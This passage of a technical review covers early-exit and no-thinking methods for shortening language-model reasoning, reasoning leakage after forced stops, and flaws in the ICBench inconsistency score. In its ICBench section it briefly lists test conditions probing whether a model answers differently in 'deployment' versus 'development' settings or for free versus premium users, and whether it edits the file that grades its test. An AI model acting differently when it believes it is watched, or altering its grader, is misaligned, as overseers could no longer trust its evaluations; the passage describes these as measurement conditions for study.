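|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics and science | 0.824 | 0.381 | 0.773 | 0.894 | 0.381 |
| gpt-oss-20b, programming | 0.510 | 0.385 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.074 |
| gpt-oss-20b, factuality | 0.611 | 0.536 | 0.594 | 0.703 | 0.095 |
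| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics and science | 0.802 | 0.469 | 0.686 | 0.865 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, programming | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.370 | 0.518 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, factuality | 0.569 | 0.524 | 0.465 | 0.683 | 0.000 |

On mathematics and science, stopping the reasoning partway lost much less accuracy than skipping it. Compared with full thinking, accuracy across the five models fell by 3 to 12 percentage points with DEER and by 31 to 50 with no thinking. The second range may be somewhat too high, because Nguyen and colleagues cap final answers at 2,048 tokens, which might have cut off a fair number of solutions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average response to an AIME problem without thinking was already 1,929 tokens long.

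Methods that kept all the accuracy saved little time. Statistical Early Exit, which tracks signs of uncertainty in the trace, matched full thinking's accuracy of 0.824 on mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, but its TITE was only 0.191 because it rarely stopped much earlier. DynaSor was less accurate than DEER (0.709 against 0.773) and less efficient (0.286 against 0.381). No method was best across all models and domains, and the highest TITE for any of them was 0.468.

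Programming was harder. On gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 1.8 points above full thinking, but with about a thousand problems, that difference could be due to chance. Its efficiency score was low because its correct programs still took far more reasoning than the oracle's. For four of the five models, no method had an efficiency score above 0.15.

The factuality results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to apply early exit to every prompt. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.524 without thinking and 0.465 with DEER, so it used more tokens with DEER and gave worse answers. The two benchmarks have more than 5,000 questions, so a gap of six points is too large to be chance. Seven of the ten methods, including DEER, scored below no thinking on this model.

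A trace cut off midway may contain a popular misconception that the model has not yet rejected. The short answers in these benchmarks could make this worse, since a model can be very confident about a single letter or a "yes" before it has considered the alternatives. But neither explanation fits every model. DEER scored higher than no thinking on three of the other four models, and on R1-Qwen3-8B it even scored higher than full thinking (0.565 against 0.540). Nguyen and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-4B often keeps reasoning after a forced stop, which may be part of the problem.

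TITE counts only the tokens used on correct answers, so a method that uses 30,000 tokens on a question and gets it wrong scores the same as one that fails after 500. An operator would still pay for the extra tokens. The oracle also sets an unrealistically high standard, because it gets up to twelve attempts at each question and keeps the first success. Some of the gap between the methods and the oracle is therefore due to luck that no stopping rule could reproduce.

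### How much a perfect rule could save

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues calculated how well three kinds of stopping rule could do if they always made the best choice. They used the accuracy they had measured at each cut to find each kind's Pareto frontier, the highest accuracy a rule can reach for each average number of thinking tokens. The percentages of tokens below are relative to full thinking, which had an accuracy of 72.33% in this analysis.

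| Kind of rule | What it chooses | Tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy | Tokens needed for the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Full thinking or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget | A token limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

A fixed budget can match any routing decision because its token limit can be zero or very high, and a separate stopping point for each trace can match any fixed budget. The ranking of the three methods was therefore certain before the experiment. The experiment measured the size of the gaps between them. Even a router that always correctly identified which questions need thinking would save less than 30% of the thinking tokens at the same accuracy. Skipping the thinking on easy questions saves little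 because they use few tokens anyway.

The figures for early exit are probably too optimistic. Its ceiling of 81% is the average of each trace's highest measured accuracy, so noise inflates both the ceiling and the 9.03-point loss between the peak and the end of the trace. Guan and colleagues checked how much this matters by using fewer than 16 trial answers at each cut. The loss was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, and 9.34 with 12, compared with 9.03 with 16. It was still shrinking at 16, so the real ceiling is likely somewhat lower than 81%.

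The computation figures are also incomplete. They count only the thinking tokens that a rule keeps, leaving out the final answer and any computation needed to decide when to stop. This analysis therefore records "no thinking" as using zero tokens, even when the model writes 2,000 tokens of working in its answer. For early exit, the figures omit the trial answers, which Nguyen and colleagues did count.

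Guan and colleagues released the measurements as a benchmark, OTBench, so that others can compare a stopping method with the frontier for its kind. They tested one published method of each of the three kinds, and each fell below its frontier. One of them, ThinkBrake, uses token probabilities instead of trial answers. At the end of each step, it compares the probability of the end-of-thought token with that of the most likely alternative, and stops the reasoning when the two are close enough.

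Fixed budgets may be easier to get right than early exit, since the software makes only one decision per question. *Adaptive Thinking* (Li, Hou and colleagues) predicts from the model's internal state whether several attempts at a question would agree, and sets a larger thinking budget where it predicts disagreement. It reports 20% to 60% fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy on models including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The prediction comes from a small trained add-on, so the method is not strictly training-free.

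### Tokens and seconds

So far, this report has measured savings in tokens, but using fewer tokens may not shorten the user's wait. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second.

| | Tokens written | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| One response with full thinking, 10,500 tokens | 10,500 | 210 seconds |
| Four parallel responses without thinking, 2,000 tokens each | 8,000 | 40 seconds |

The parallel responses cut the waiting time by 81% but the number of tokens by only 24%. With six responses instead of four, the user would still wait 40 seconds, but the model would write 12,000 tokens, more than with full thinking. The lengths in the example are close to what Zhang and colleagues measured on AIME 2024. The example leaves out accuracy, and a vote among four responses may not make up for the thinking that was cut. It also assumes that the hardware can run four responses at once at full speed.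 If each ran at only 40 tokens per second, the wait would be 50 seconds.

The same distinction applies to Ma and colleagues' results. A ninefold reduction in latency means that the longest parallel response had about one-ninth as many tokens as the full one. Running more than nine responses of that length in parallel would use more tokens in total, though the user would probably still get an answer sooner.

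Early exit can save tokens but still take longer, because each trial answer interrupts the reasoning. The length of the interruption depends partly on the key-value cache, where the server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the cache is still available afterward, the model can continue immediately. Otherwise, it has to process the whole trace again, which adds time but no new tokens.

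Nguyen and colleagues assume that the cache always works perfectly and that managing it takes no time. They also altered one method because the checks in its original version invalidated the cache. These choices allow a fair comparison of token counts that doesn't depend on hardware. But, as they acknowledge, their results don't establish how long any method takes. The actual time would also depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests from different users.

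Measured time savings have sometimes been poor. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), the paper that introduced PUMA, one of the ten audited methods, reports timings on two DeepSeek models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It reports that DEER was slower than full thinking on both, while DynaSor was faster on the smaller model and much slower on the larger one. PUMA was 1.40 times as fast as full thinking on the smaller model and 1.28 times as fast on the larger one. It interrupts the model less often because it requests a trial answer only when it finds signs that the reasoning has become repetitive.

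PUMA's developers ran this comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. In the audit, by contrast, DEER had a clearly better TITE than PUMA on mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, at 0.381 against 0.278. The models and hardware differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the method with the better token score isn't necessarily the faster one.

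*GLOBE* (2026), which introduces another early-exit method, comes closer to measuring what a user would experience. It runs all the methods on the same serving software and measures the total time during which any request is active, including trial answers, counting overlapping work only once. On most of its benchmarks, however, its token counts cover only the reasoning and answer that remain in the final response, so a discarded trial answer adds to the time but not to the tokens. Nguyen and colleagues would count those tokens too, so the same run of DEER would have a higher token count in their paper than in *GLOBE*.

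## Does the model stop reasoning when it is told to?

Some models nearly always stop, while others often continue reasoning in the answering stage. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues call this reasoning leakage in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026). Such a response has a short thinking stage but may contain almost as much reasoning as one that wasn't shortened. It therefore uses more tokens than its thinking trace suggests, and it is poor evidence of how a model behaves when it reasons less.

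In the pens example, suppose the software closes the thinking stage after "Four times £2 is £8." A model that stops cleanly goes straight to its explanation. A model that leaks might first do the check it would have done anyway, writing "Wait, is £2 the price of one pen? No, of a pack. So £8", and then produce its own end-of-thought token, even though the thinking stage is already closed.

### A second end-of-thought token

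Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, used these second tokens to measure leakage. They ran the early-exit methods DEER and DynaSor on four models and 2,087 questions from five mathematics and science benchmarks. When a method stopped a trace, the software injected an end-of-thought token and then let the model write its answer freely. The table shows how many responses contained a second end-of-thought token, averaged over the benchmarks.

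| Model | DEER | DynaSor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much. Koh and colleagues suspect that training also matters. The averages make leakage look more common than it was, because they give 30 AIME problems the same weight as 1,319 easy word problems from GSM8K. Under DEER, 178 of R1-Distill-14B's 2,087 responses (8.5%) had a second token.

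No second token appeared when a model had ended its own thinking. After a forced stop, how often a second token appeared depended on how much reasoning the stop had removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, the rate was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths.

The text before the second token looks like the missing reasoning. When DEER stopped R1-Distill-14B on AIME problems and the model leaked, it typically wrote 4,674 tokens before the second token and 463 after it. "Wait" typically appeared 22 times in the first part and not at all in the second. Across 168 leaking responses from this model, the length of the first part correlated with the amount of thinking the early exit had removed (0.67), and the length of the second part correlated with the length of the model's normal answer (0.71). This is the pattern to expect if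 the model first finishes its interrupted reasoning and then writes its usual answer.

### What happens when the leak is stopped

When a language model writes a token, components called attention heads give every earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the new one. Each head's weights add up to 1. Koh and colleagues suspected that the injected end-of-thought token received too little weight to work as a signal to stop.

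To test this, they added a constant α to the score from which each head calculates the injected token's weight. If the weight would normally be w, it becomes

w′ = w·e^α / (1 − w + w·e^α)

With α = 4, a weight of 1% rises to about 36%. The change applied only during the answering stage, so the model continued from the same trace with and without it.

For R1-Distill-14B under DEER, increasing attention to the injected token reduced the average rate of second tokens from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answering stage from 1,252 tokens to 667. Increasing attention to the token just before it made leakage worse, and two other positions showed no clear effect. The injected token therefore influences whether the model stops. It is less clear that weak attention to it causes leakage, because when Koh and colleagues reduced that attention, answers became longer but the rate of second tokens fell slightly,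 to 13.3%.

The average accuracy of R1-Distill-14B rose from 73.3% to 75.1%, which makes the leaked reasoning look like pure waste. Separating the responses that had leaked from the others gives a different picture. These are the numbers of correct answers on MATH500:

| Responses under DEER | Questions | Correct normally | Correct with extra attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a second token | 99 | 91 (91.9%) | 79 (79.8%) |
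| Without a second token | 401 | 346 (86.3%) | 359 (89.5%) |
| All | 500 | 437 (87.4%) | 438 (87.6%) |

On questions where the model had leaked reasoning, suppressing it reduced the number of correct answers by 12. On GSM8K, accuracy on the 44 affected questions fell from 84.1% to 68.2%. The leaked reasoning helped because DEER had stopped some traces before they contained enough to answer the question. QwQ-32B's results on MATH500 fit this explanation. When its trial answer at the stopping point was wrong, it wrote a second token 76.6% of the time.

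Part of the 12-point fall may come from how the groups were formed. A response counts as affected only if its leaked reasoning ended with a second end-of-thought token. Across the five benchmarks, another 41 of R1-Distill-14B's responses included "Wait" in the answering stage but ran out of tokens before producing one. These responses had probably leaked too, but they are in the other group. Extra attention may have helped some of them reach an answer, which would explain some of that group's gain.

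The number of correct answers in the bottom row changed by only one, but at least 25 of the 500 answers switched between right and wrong.

Simpler changes reduced leakage about as well. Injecting two end-of-thought tokens in a row lowered the rate at which the model wrote another one itself to 4.4%. Adding a phrase that announces the answer just before the injected token lowered that rate to 0.1%, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Preventing the model from writing another end-of-thought token did not help. The answering stage grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%, presumably because the model kept reasoning but could no longer mark where it had finished.

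### Differences between models

Extra attention had much less effect on QwQ-32B, whose rate under DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. It also wrote an end-of-thought token in 60.3% of responses when Koh and colleagues gave it an empty thinking stage, compared with at most 3.4% for the other three models. They conclude that QwQ-32B learned this pattern during training.

In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined by hand the same model's responses to NoThinking. They used the usual dummy sentence and also instructed the model to answer straight after the words "The final answer is". On MATH500, QwQ-32B answered only 118 of 500 questions directly, using an average of 29 tokens and getting 52.5% right. On 379 questions it resumed reasoning and wrote a second end-of-thought token, using an average of 9,296 tokens and getting 97.6% right. On the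 remaining three it reasoned without marking the end.

QwQ-32B answered 71.9% of GSM8K questions directly, and only 37.8% of those answers were correct. It got at least 94% of the same questions right when it was free to think, so it often skipped reasoning that it needed. As a result, its overall accuracy under NoThinking was lower on GSM8K (53.3%) than on the harder benchmark (87.0%). The demand for an immediate answer probably made the direct responses worse than they would be under ordinary NoThinking, which lets the model write out a solution.

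So a single average for "QwQ-32B without thinking" combines two very different kinds of response, in proportions that depend on the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also found that when the model answered directly, attention at the first token of the response went more to the dummy thinking text and less to the user's question than when the model resumed reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues audited ten early-exit methods on newer models. They counted a response as leaking if the answering stage contained a thinking tag or a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually".

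| Model | Leakage after a forced stop |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Nearly 50% after early stops, still substantial later, and rising again towards the end of the trace |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Considerable after early stops, then generally falling |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | A sharp peak after the earliest stops, then a rapid fall |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 20% after early stops, close to zero later |
| gpt-oss-20b | Almost none at any point |

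Waiting longer before stopping usually helps, but Qwen3.5-4B is an exception. The model may keep reasoning even when the trace already contains enough to answer.

These rates are approximate because in many leaking responses the only sign was a word such as "wait". An ordinary explanation can contain "actually", and a model can carry out a long calculation without using any of the listed words. The measure also counts a single "hmm" the same as 4,000 tokens of renewed reasoning. Counting only second end-of-thought tokens avoids the false alarms but misses some leaks. In tests by Koh and colleagues, up to 4.3% of a model's responses included "Wait" in a completed answer without a second end-of-thought token.

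A model that stops reasoning when told to can still answer poorly. Even gpt-oss-20b, which leaked the least reasoning, was much less accurate when it skipped thinking.

### Interruptions and panic

Wu and colleagues studied the case of a user who becomes impatient while a model is reasoning. They recorded full traces on mathematics and programming problems from several open models, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small-1.2, then interrupted each trace at points between 10% and 90% of its length.

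In a hard interruption, the software ended the model's thinking stage. Accuracy was generally higher when the interruption came later. On AIME and the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, early interruptions often made the final answer longer, sometimes ten times as long as after full thinking. A user who stops the model to get a quick answer may still have to wait while it continues reasoning in its answer.

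Starting the final answer for the model, as a hard budget does with "Final Answer:", made mathematics responses shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on programming because the models continued reasoning in code comments. In one example, a model had to decide which roads in a network are essential to the shortest route. It began writing a program, but when it reached the condition for deciding whether a road is essential, it wrote dozens of comment lines, including "So I'm stuck again," in which it proposed and rejected versions of that condition.

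A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one question, Ben is twice as old as Chris, who is 4, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. When interrupted, the model gave Caroline's age as 12, then worked through the problem and gave 24. Koh and colleagues took the last answer, which makes this response correct, but a grader that took the first would mark it wrong. Two studies of consistency could therefore record different answers from the same text.

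A soft interruption left the thinking stage open. The software added a few sentences to the trace, written as if by the model, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that the model would finish promptly. This resembles a prompted budget given partway through the reasoning. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b generally shortened their reasoning, while Magistral changed little. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request.

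Accuracy held up on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this loss to what they call panic, in which a model abandons its reasoning almost immediately after the request. They count a response as panic if the model closes its thinking stage after using less than 1% of its remaining context, or fewer than 300 tokens if 30,000 remain. They attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic in one place and over 90% of new errors in another, so its exact share is uncertain.

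Combining two ways of shortening a model's reasoning can add their problems together. Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of its AIME responses when the request came 30% of the way through. When the model was also following Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for very terse reasoning steps, the rate rose to 13.1% and accuracy fell further. Chain of Draft also did not prevent leakage. After a hard interruption at the same point, answers were 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

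The study also tested corrections to the question that arrived mid-trace. Models often generated text doubting a correction and continued with the original question, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late. To address this, the study added a sentence in the model's voice saying that it had verified the correction. This solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH500, but not on harder tasks. The announcing phrase that Koh and colleagues placed before the end-of-thought token may work similarly. In both cases, the model followed an inserted signal more reliably when the surrounding text led up to it.

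### Models with a built-in no-thinking mode

Qwen3 and several other model families can run with thinking turned off. Qwen3's software does this by starting the response with an empty thinking stage, as in one variant of NoThinking. But the developer has also trained Qwen3 to answer directly after that stage, which should make leakage less likely.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that turning thinking off only partly stops a model from reasoning. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,395 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 24%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode, used 1,729 tokens and scored 7%. In one response with thinking off, Qwen3-8B worked through a geometry problem, wrote "Wait" and corrected itself before giving its answer.

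A judge model classified 92% to 100% of Qwen3's responses with thinking off as containing reasoning. Whether these responses count as failures depends on the definition of leakage. The example prompt asked the model to "reason step by step", so a worked solution follows the instructions. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" were rare in this mode. On MATH500, they appeared 646 times across all of Qwen3-8B's responses, compared with 83,703 times with thinking on. *Beyond Correctness (2026)*, a benchmark for models that also process images, uses an even broader definition that counts "let us analyze step by step" as leakage even when a tidy list follows.

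To avoid differences between model generations, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of one base model, using only long reasoning, only direct solutions, or a mixture of both. On MATH500, the version trained only on direct solutions used 430 tokens and got 53% right. The mixed version, with thinking off, used 2,971 tokens and got 77% right, and its responses contained 64,622 words that signal reconsideration. Learning to think had changed how the model answered with thinking off. Some changes to training reduced this effect, such as teaching the model to reason first and introducing direct answers later. Their full training method shortened responses on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 without reducing accuracy.

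Further training can also make leakage worse. Developers sometimes use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers with thinking off, rewarding it whenever its final answer is correct. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026). On 90 AIME problems with thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of words and phrases that signal rechecking rose from 1.3 to 13.0.

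Most of the trained model's gain in accuracy seems to come from reasoning it could already do with thinking on, rather than from a new way of solving problems that happened to take more words. Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between thinking on and thinking off. While the trained model wrote its answers, they reset that part to the values it had before training. This removed 75% of the gain, whereas resetting a random part of the same size removed none of it.

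Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with three models and three training methods. Among nine trained versions that had improved and moved towards thinking mode, between 42% and 79% of the gain depended on leaked thinking. They also pushed each original model's internal activity towards its thinking mode without any training, which recovered 92% to 110% of the gain achieved by that model's best trained version.

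The empty thinking stage appears to suppress reasoning through attention, much as the injected token does in early exit. When Zhu and colleagues blocked just 5% of Qwen3-8B's attention heads from attending to the empty stage, the model's internal activity moved 78% of the way towards thinking mode. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads moved it only 3% of the way. Reinforcement learning changed the model largely through the same heads.

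These studies use "leakage" for a change in the model's weights, so they don't test training-free shortening. But they matter to anyone who turns thinking off in a downloaded model, because its "no thinking" setting may suppress less reasoning after an update than before. Someone comparing two versions with thinking off could then conclude that the newer one gives better direct answers when it is mostly reasoning for longer.

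### What thinking-token counts leave out

Many comparisons plot accuracy against the number of tokens in the thinking stage. Wu and colleagues point out that this assumes the answering stage is short and stays about the same length. QwQ-32B's averages across the five benchmarks used by Koh and colleagues show that this assumption can be misleading.

| QwQ-32B | Thinking tokens | Answering tokens | Total | Accuracy |
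|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 4,868 | 636 | 5,504 | 83.1% |
| DEER | 2,707 | 2,282 | 4,989 | 83.2% |
| DynaSor | 2,092 | 2,055 | 4,147 | 84.2% |
| Empty thinking stage | 0 | 4,794 | 4,794 | 79.7% |

DEER saves 44% of tokens when only thinking tokens are counted, but only 9%, or 515 tokens, when both stages are counted. The 9% figure excludes DEER's trial answers, and there can be up to ten of these per question, each up to 30 tokens long. Counting both stages also changes the ranking, because an empty thinking stage uses more tokens in total than DynaSor and is less accurate.

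The size of the error depends on the model. For R1-Distill-14B, DEER's saving drops from 22% to 4% when the answering stage is included. For Qwen3-14B, which rarely leaks, it drops only from 32% to 26%. These totals may slightly understate early exit's savings, since Koh and colleagues gave its answers a separate token allowance, which let some run longer than the original methods would permit. Even so, leaving out the answering stage clearly overstates the savings for a model that leaks heavily, and such a model's accuracy holds up partly because it keeps reasoning.

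The same problem affects tests of consistency. If QwQ-32B gives the same answers with full thinking and with an empty thinking stage, its answers may not depend on the reasoning. But its responses with an empty thinking stage are only 13% shorter in total, so the model may equally have reasoned both times. To tell which, a researcher would have to measure the answering stage as well, and separately analyse the responses where the model stopped reasoning and those where the reasoning leaked into the answer.

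## How is inconsistency measured, and what can distort the score?

ICBench gives a model the same question under two conditions and counts how often its answers differ. Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the score subtracts that variation. Given many answers per question, the subtraction keeps a model from looking inconsistent merely because it makes more mistakes, but part of this distortion remains when there are only a few. Responses that run out of tokens can also count as changed answers, and the subtraction does little to correct for this.

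### What ICBench compares

Yang and colleagues look for three kinds of inconsistency:

- **Across framings:** the model changes its answer when the setting or format of the question changes.
- **Under cues:** the model changes its answer when the prompt contains a hint or suggestion. The benchmark's own name for this is inconsistency between training objectives and learned behavior, because developers want the model to solve the problem and not to follow the hint.
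- **Between reasoning and explanation:** the final answer differs from the conclusion of the thinking trace, the explanation presents a guess as careful working, or the response never mentions the framing or cue that changed the answer.

The table lists the four framings, followed by the eight cues in five groups.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A strictly regulated "deployment" setting or an unrestricted "development" setting | Mathematics, harmful requests |
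| Customer | A free-tier user or a premium user | Mathematics, harmful requests |
| Format | An open question or multiple choice | Mathematics |
| Words and deeds | A question about the model's opinion or about what it would do | Opinions and ethics |
| Suggested answer (three cues) | The user believes the answer is A, a top student called John chose A, or earlier examples all had the answer A | Multiple-choice mathematics |
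| Social pressure | Most students chose A | Multiple-choice mathematics |
| Encouragement | The model has been right with A before | Multiple-choice mathematics |
| Answer pattern (two cues) | The model's last three answers were A, or three solved examples all have the answer A | Multiple-choice mathematics |
| Chance to cheat | The model could edit the file that grades the test | Multiple-choice mathematics |

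The mathematics problems come from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, the harmful requests from AdvBench, and the questions on opinions and ethics from the Words and Deeds Consistency Test. Yang and colleagues ran eight open models with full thinking: distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion. They report results for NoThinking and the prompted budget on four of these: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, and the smallest and largest DeepSeek models.

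GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels two responses to the same question as consistent or inconsistent. For mathematics it compares only the final answers, and for requests it checks whether the model helped or refused. Differences in style don't count, and neither do partial refusals.

Yang and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in its verdicts, and they don't report how often it agrees with a person or with itself. If the judge wrongly reports inconsistency at the same rate in every comparison, the subtraction removes those errors. But matching "£8" in an open answer to option B is harder than matching B to B, and any extra mistakes there would look like an effect of the format.

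The judge has a harder job with explanations. To find hidden cues, it reads a response along with the cue and is told as fact that the cue changed the model's behavior. A single changed answer does not establish this, because the model might have answered differently anyway. ICBench also calculates these rates only over cases it has already found inconsistent. If shortening the reasoning makes different questions inconsistent, the rates before and after cover different sets of questions.

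### The normalized inconsistency score

Suppose a model answers the pens question four times without a cue and gives B, B, B and C. It then answers four times with a hint that names A and gives A, A, B and B. The normalized inconsistency score compares these answers in four steps.

1. Compare every pair of answers given without the cue. Four answers make six pairs, and the three pairs that include C disagree. The disagreement within this condition is w = 3/6 = 0.5.
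2. Compare every answer given with the cue to every answer given without it. Ten of these 16 pairs disagree, so the disagreement between conditions is b = 10/16 = 0.625.
3. Subtract, and replace a negative result with zero: max(0, b − w) = 0.125.
4. Average the results of step 3 over all questions, and divide by 1 minus the average of w. With only this question, the score is 0.125 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

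In general,

score = average of max(0, b − w) / (1 − average of w)

With N answers per condition, step 1 has N(N − 1)/2 pairs and step 2 has N². To save computation, Yang and colleagues compare at most S randomly chosen pairs. Their printed formulas divide by the larger of S and the number of pairs, which would understate the disagreement whenever the two differ. They presumably meant the smaller.

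The division in step 4 makes the score easier to interpret. For example, suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other options. If it follows a hint to a wrong option in 30% of its responses and otherwise answers as usual, b − w is about 0.23 with many samples. The division brings the score to 0.29, which is close to the true rate of 30%.

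But for a model with 60% accuracy, the same rate of hint-following gives a score of only 0.20, because the model's answers already differ so often that the hint adds less disagreement. The score can therefore understate the effect of a cue on a weaker model, which matters when shortening has made the model less accurate.

The score can be zero even when a hint affects the model's answers. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time, but a hint makes it answer A every time. Two answers given without the hint disagree half the time. An answer given without the hint and one given with it also disagree half the time, because the first is B half the time. The two rates are equal, so the score is zero, although the hint has changed half of the model's answers.

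### How accuracy affects disagreement

Without the subtraction, a less accurate model would usually look less consistent. If a is the accuracy on a four-option question and the model spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, two independent answers disagree with probability

1 − a² − (1 − a)² / 3

At 90% accuracy the expected disagreement is 19%, and at 60% it is 59%. A researcher who compared one answer given with a cue to one given without it would therefore find about three times as much disagreement at 60% accuracy, even if the cue had no effect on either model. Under the same assumptions, the drop in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured on MMLU without thinking (63.4% to 51.2%) would by itself raise disagreement from 55% to 66%.

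When a model gets a question wrong more than once, it often gives the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, generated eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. On GPQA-Diamond, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 77% of the time with thinking on and 65% with it off. If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time. Wrong answers matched more often with thinking on in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. Nine comparisons had enough problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the difference remained in all nine when only those problems were counted.

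Turning thinking off can thus increase disagreement both by adding errors and by making wrong answers less likely to match. The number of errors matters more here. Even if wrong answers match 65% of the time, disagreement at 60% accuracy is still 54%.

Researchers have confused accuracy with other properties before. An earlier test measured faithfulness by how often a model's answer changed when it had no chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that models performing no better than chance could score as highly unfaithful simply because they preferred certain answer options.

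ICBench's subtraction deals with the basic problem because a cue with no effect leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. This makes b and w equal on average, whatever the accuracy. At 60% accuracy, for example, both are about 59%, so their difference is zero on average.

A low score is still not necessarily good, since a model that always chose A would score zero on every ICBench cue. For this reason, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which measures agreement across different wordings of a prompt, also reports task performance. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy for the models whose reasoning they shortened, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a more consistent model is also more accurate.

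### Why a few samples can create an effect

The subtraction works on average, but step 3 sets negative differences to zero before averaging. Chance makes b − w positive on some questions and negative on others. Without the negative values to offset the positive ones, the average is positive even when the cue does nothing.

With two answers per condition, we can work this out by hand. Suppose A and B are equally likely, with or without the cue.

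- Half the time, the two answers without the cue agree, so w = 0. Each answer with the cue has an even chance of differing from them, so b averages 0.5, and so does the difference.
- Half the time, they disagree, so w = 1. Each answer with the cue then matches exactly one of them, so b = 0.5. The difference is −0.5, which becomes zero.

Changing negative differences to zero raises the average difference from 0 to 0.25. Since w averages 0.5, the expected values give a score of 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for a cue with no effect.

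More answers reduce the bias. The next table gives the expected values when the cue has no effect, every question has two possible answers, and the model is equally accurate on all of them.

| Answers per condition | Score at 90% accuracy | Score at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Accuracy can still distort the score when the samples are small. With two answers per condition, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% raises the score by 0.35, which readers could easily mistake for a greater response to cues. With eight answers, the same fall raises it by only 0.02. These numbers would change if there were more possible answers, but the bias would remain whenever the sampled answers vary.

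Yang and colleagues say that they generated N answers per condition, but they don't give the value of N. They capped the number of pairs, which suggests that N wasn't tiny. Without N, readers can't calculate how much of a reported score is bias. This matters particularly for their main claim, that shortening increases inconsistency, because the bias grows when accuracy falls. The bias could explain much of a large difference if they drew only two answers per condition, but not if they drew dozens.

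The usual remedy is to keep negative values. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) has the same problem with a different statistic, which measures how strongly two sets of values depend on each other. The simple estimate is positive on average even for unrelated values, while a corrected version can be slightly negative. Researchers often report a negative final estimate as zero, which does much less harm than replacing negative values for each question before averaging, as ICBench does.

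### What a changed answer means

A high score shows that answers changed, but not that they moved towards the hint. In the pens example, the answers D, D, B and B would give the same score of 0.25 as A, A, B and B, even though nobody suggested D. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples of inconsistency under cues, Qwen3-0.6B answered B without a hint and C after a hint that named A.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, separates these possibilities by reporting both the flip rate, the share of answers that changed, and hint adherence, the share that chose the hinted option. It also tests hints toward right answers separately from hints toward wrong ones. In ICBench, seven of the eight cues point to A, whatever the correct answer is. When the correct answer is A, a model that follows the cue may look sound.

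ICBench's cue prompts also differ from the ordinary prompt in more than the hint. The ordinary prompt only asks the model to answer the question. The cue prompt describes someone who needs help with a mathematics problem, says that the model has internal notes, and lets it decide whether to use them. Any of this text could affect the answer. Subtracting w removes the randomness in the model's answers to one fixed prompt, but not its sensitivity to new wording.

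This sensitivity can be large. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ICBench, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. The model changed its answer on 14.1% of them when they paraphrased one sentence, and on 14.9% when they changed the patient's gender. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% alone isn't evidence of gender bias.

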